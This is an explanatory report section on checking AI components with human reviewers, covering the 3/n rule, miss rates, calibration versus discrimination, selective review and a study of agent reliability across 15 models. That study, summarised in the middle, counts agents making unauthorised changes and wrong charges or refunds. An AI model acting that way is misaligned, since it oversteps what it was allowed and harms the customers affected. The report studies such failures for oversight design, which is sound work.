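After 300 notes without an error, the true error rate could still be about 1%. Showing that it is below one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 error-free notes. *We Fixed the Scorer First, and Cluster Correction Killed Our Own Planted-Defect* (2026) reports a similar limit on its own results. A second AI model agreed with the original judgement on all 40 items it checked, but the true rate of disagreement could still be about 7%, so 40 items are far too few to confirm an error rate of around 0.5%. Even perfect agreement would not rule out errors that both models make.

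For the miss rate, n is the number of errors the reviewer saw, not the number of outputs. A reviewer who catches all of 30 errors could still have a miss rate of 10%. If the component errs in 1% of cases, someone has to check about 3,000 outputs to find 30 errors. Planted errors can provide 30 in an afternoon, which is a strong reason to use them despite their faults.

The rule also assumes independent trials. Three hundred notes by one doctor with quiet, fluent patients say little about a noisy emergency department.

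### When errors become rare

A measured miss rate may not last, because reviewers can change how carefully they check as the component improves. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) gives the example of a nine-line draft in which each line takes 3 minutes to check and an error that gets through wastes 10 hours. A full check takes 27 minutes, so it is worthwhile only if the chance of an error is above 27 in 600, or 4.5%. If the only choices are to check everything or nothing, a reviewer who follows this arithmetic checks everything when 5% of drafts are wrong and nothing when 4% are, so the better component leaves more errors in the final text.

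The paper tested this on an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, by telling it the error rate. Claude checked more as the rate rose, but did not switch abruptly at 4.5%. At 5%, it checked every line in 54% of cases. The experiment gives no direct evidence about people, who also get tired and may not know the error rate.

Strigini and colleagues expected that mammography readers might become less attentive if the software seemed more dependable. They added that the software misses cancers so rarely in practice that readers may not notice an improvement. A hospital's announcement of a better version could therefore affect readers' attention more than the improvement itself.

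Planting errors regularly could keep reviewers alert, and *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends tracking how many they catch over time. But planting also makes errors more common, so the test may understate the miss rate in normal work. Spreading a few planted errors over several months would reduce this problem, but results would take longer.

Changing the order of work may also help. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* suggests that reviewers record their own judgement before they see the machine's. In *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, participants who searched a mammogram before seeing the computer's cues missed fewer cancers overall than those who saw both together. However, they missed more of the cancers that the computer had marked correctly (11% compared with 6%). A doctor replying to a patient could similarly decide how urgent the problem is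 before opening the AI draft, though this would take up some of the time the draft saves.

### Four aspects of reliability in 15 models

A single error rate also doesn't show how a component fails. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) divide reliability into four parts. They tested agents, which act through other software, but most of their measures also apply to components.

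- Consistency is whether the system gets the same result when it repeats a task. For each task, the score is (2 × share of successful attempts − 1)². Five successes in five attempts score 1, and so do five failures. Three successes in five score only 0.04.
- Robustness is accuracy under changed conditions divided by normal accuracy. The changes include technical faults, different data formats and reworded instructions.
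- Predictability is whether the system's stated confidence matches its results and separates its successes from its failures.
- Safety depends on how often the system breaks a rule, such as a ban on unauthorised changes, and on how serious the violations are.

The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The models attempted 165 general research tasks from the GAIA test and 26 customer service tasks from τ-bench, five times each. Accuracy rose considerably over this period, but the overall reliability score, which leaves out safety, rose only slightly. Reliability improved moderately on the customer service tasks and hardly at all on GAIA.

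Consistency remained low even though the researchers turned off deliberate randomness where the models allowed it. Most models handled technical faults well, but many did worse with reworded instructions. The newest models broke fewer rules. The most common violations were wrong charges or refunds. The researchers used two tests, with one software set-up for each, and did not include any of the newer models that Artificial Analysis tested in the autumn.

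A reviewer can learn to look for an error that always occurs in the same place. An intermittent error is harder to anticipate, but running the software twice can reveal it, which is how the researchers found Whisper's invented sentences.

Rabanser and colleagues argue that unreliable output is less of a problem when a person approves it first, and call an inconsistent suggestion in that case "merely annoying, not dangerous". This assumes that the reviewer misses few errors. That may be true of a programmer who can run the suggested code, but the doctors who approved a reply suggesting a stomach bug when the child had ketoacidosis gave much less protection.

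### Calibration without the ability to flag errors

If a component could flag outputs that were likely to be wrong, people could concentrate on those. Rabanser and colleagues measure two easily confused properties. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the share of correct answers. Discrimination is how often a correct answer gets a higher confidence than a wrong one.

Suppose three models each answer the same 100 questions and get 80 right.

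| Model | Stated confidence | Correct answers in each group | Calibration | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% for all 100 | 80 of 100 | 15 points too high | 0.5 |
| B | 80% for all 100 | 80 of 100 | Perfect | 0.5 |
| C | 98% for 50, 62% for 50 | 49 of 50, 31 of 50 | Perfect | 0.78 |

A discrimination of 0.5 is no better than chance (ties count as half). A developer could turn model A into model B by lowering every confidence score by 15 points. Calibration would go from poor to perfect, but the user would know no more about which 20 answers were wrong. Someone with time to check 50 answers would leave ten errors unchecked on average with model B, and one with model C.

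The tests showed a similar pattern. Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, especially Anthropic's. Discrimination generally improved in customer service but not on GAIA, where some of the most recent models did worse than older ones. Confidence scores that a company advertises as well calibrated may therefore be accurate on average but still not show a reviewer which outputs to check.

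### Sending only doubtful outputs to a reviewer

Many organisations would like people to check only the outputs that software marks as doubtful. Let d be the share of wrong outputs that the software sends to a reviewer. If the reviewer spoils nothing, the joint failure rate becomes:

joint failure rate = p × (1 − d) + p × d × m

The first part consists of errors nobody reviews, so even a perfect reviewer cannot reduce it. In the example with easy and hard items, if the software identifies every hard item and sends only those to the reviewer, she has a tenth as many outputs to read.

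| Items reviewed | Miss rate on hard items | Wrong after review |
|---|---|---|
| All | 80% | 3.46% |
| Hard only, same care as before | 80% | 4.18% |
| Hard only, more care | 50% | 2.95% |

Selective review lets fewer errors through than full review only if the reviewer uses the extra time to bring her miss rate on hard items below about 62%. If the organisation fills that time with more work, more errors will get through. The example also assumes that the software identifies every hard item, which few components could do.

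*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated this choice for SNAP, the US food assistance programme. It initially assumed that AI flags 80% of the errors it can detect and that human reviewers correct 80% of those flagged. When the share flagged fell to 60%, 17 jurisdictions reached their target by reviewing only flagged cases, and 25 did so by also reviewing some unflagged cases. When the share of flagged errors that reviewers corrected fell to 60% instead, the figures were 17 and 24. The two changes had similar effects because the share of errors corrected, d × (1 − m), falls from 64% to 48% either way.

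The assumed quality of the reviewer can matter more than the quality of the software. *READY or Not* (2026) calculated how many cases AI agents would have to pass to people to meet various reliability targets. When it lowered the assumed success rate of human review from 90% to 80%, the average share of cases needing review rose by 23 percentage points. Under 311 of the 496 policies it considered, people had to review every case. Both success rates were assumed, so an organisation that has not measured its own reviewers cannot know which result applies to it.

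Software can also flag doubtful output by comparing two models' answers. *Double Triangle Annotation* (2026) describes a system for transcribing historical documents in which a person sees only the entries on which two models disagree. If each model errs on 10% of entries and the errors are independent, both are wrong on about 1% of entries, and the share with the same wrong answer is smaller. The researchers try to make the models' errors differ by pairing a text-recognition program with a language model that can read images. If the errors were as strongly correlated as in the image test, both models would be wrong on nearly 8% of entries, and those on which they gave the same wrong answer would go into the record without review.

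Whichever method an organisation uses, it can estimate d only by checking some outputs that the software did not mark as doubtful. If reviewers check a random sample of 100 such outputs and find no errors, the 3/n rule implies that the true error rate could still be as high as about 3%, even if the reviewers catch every error.
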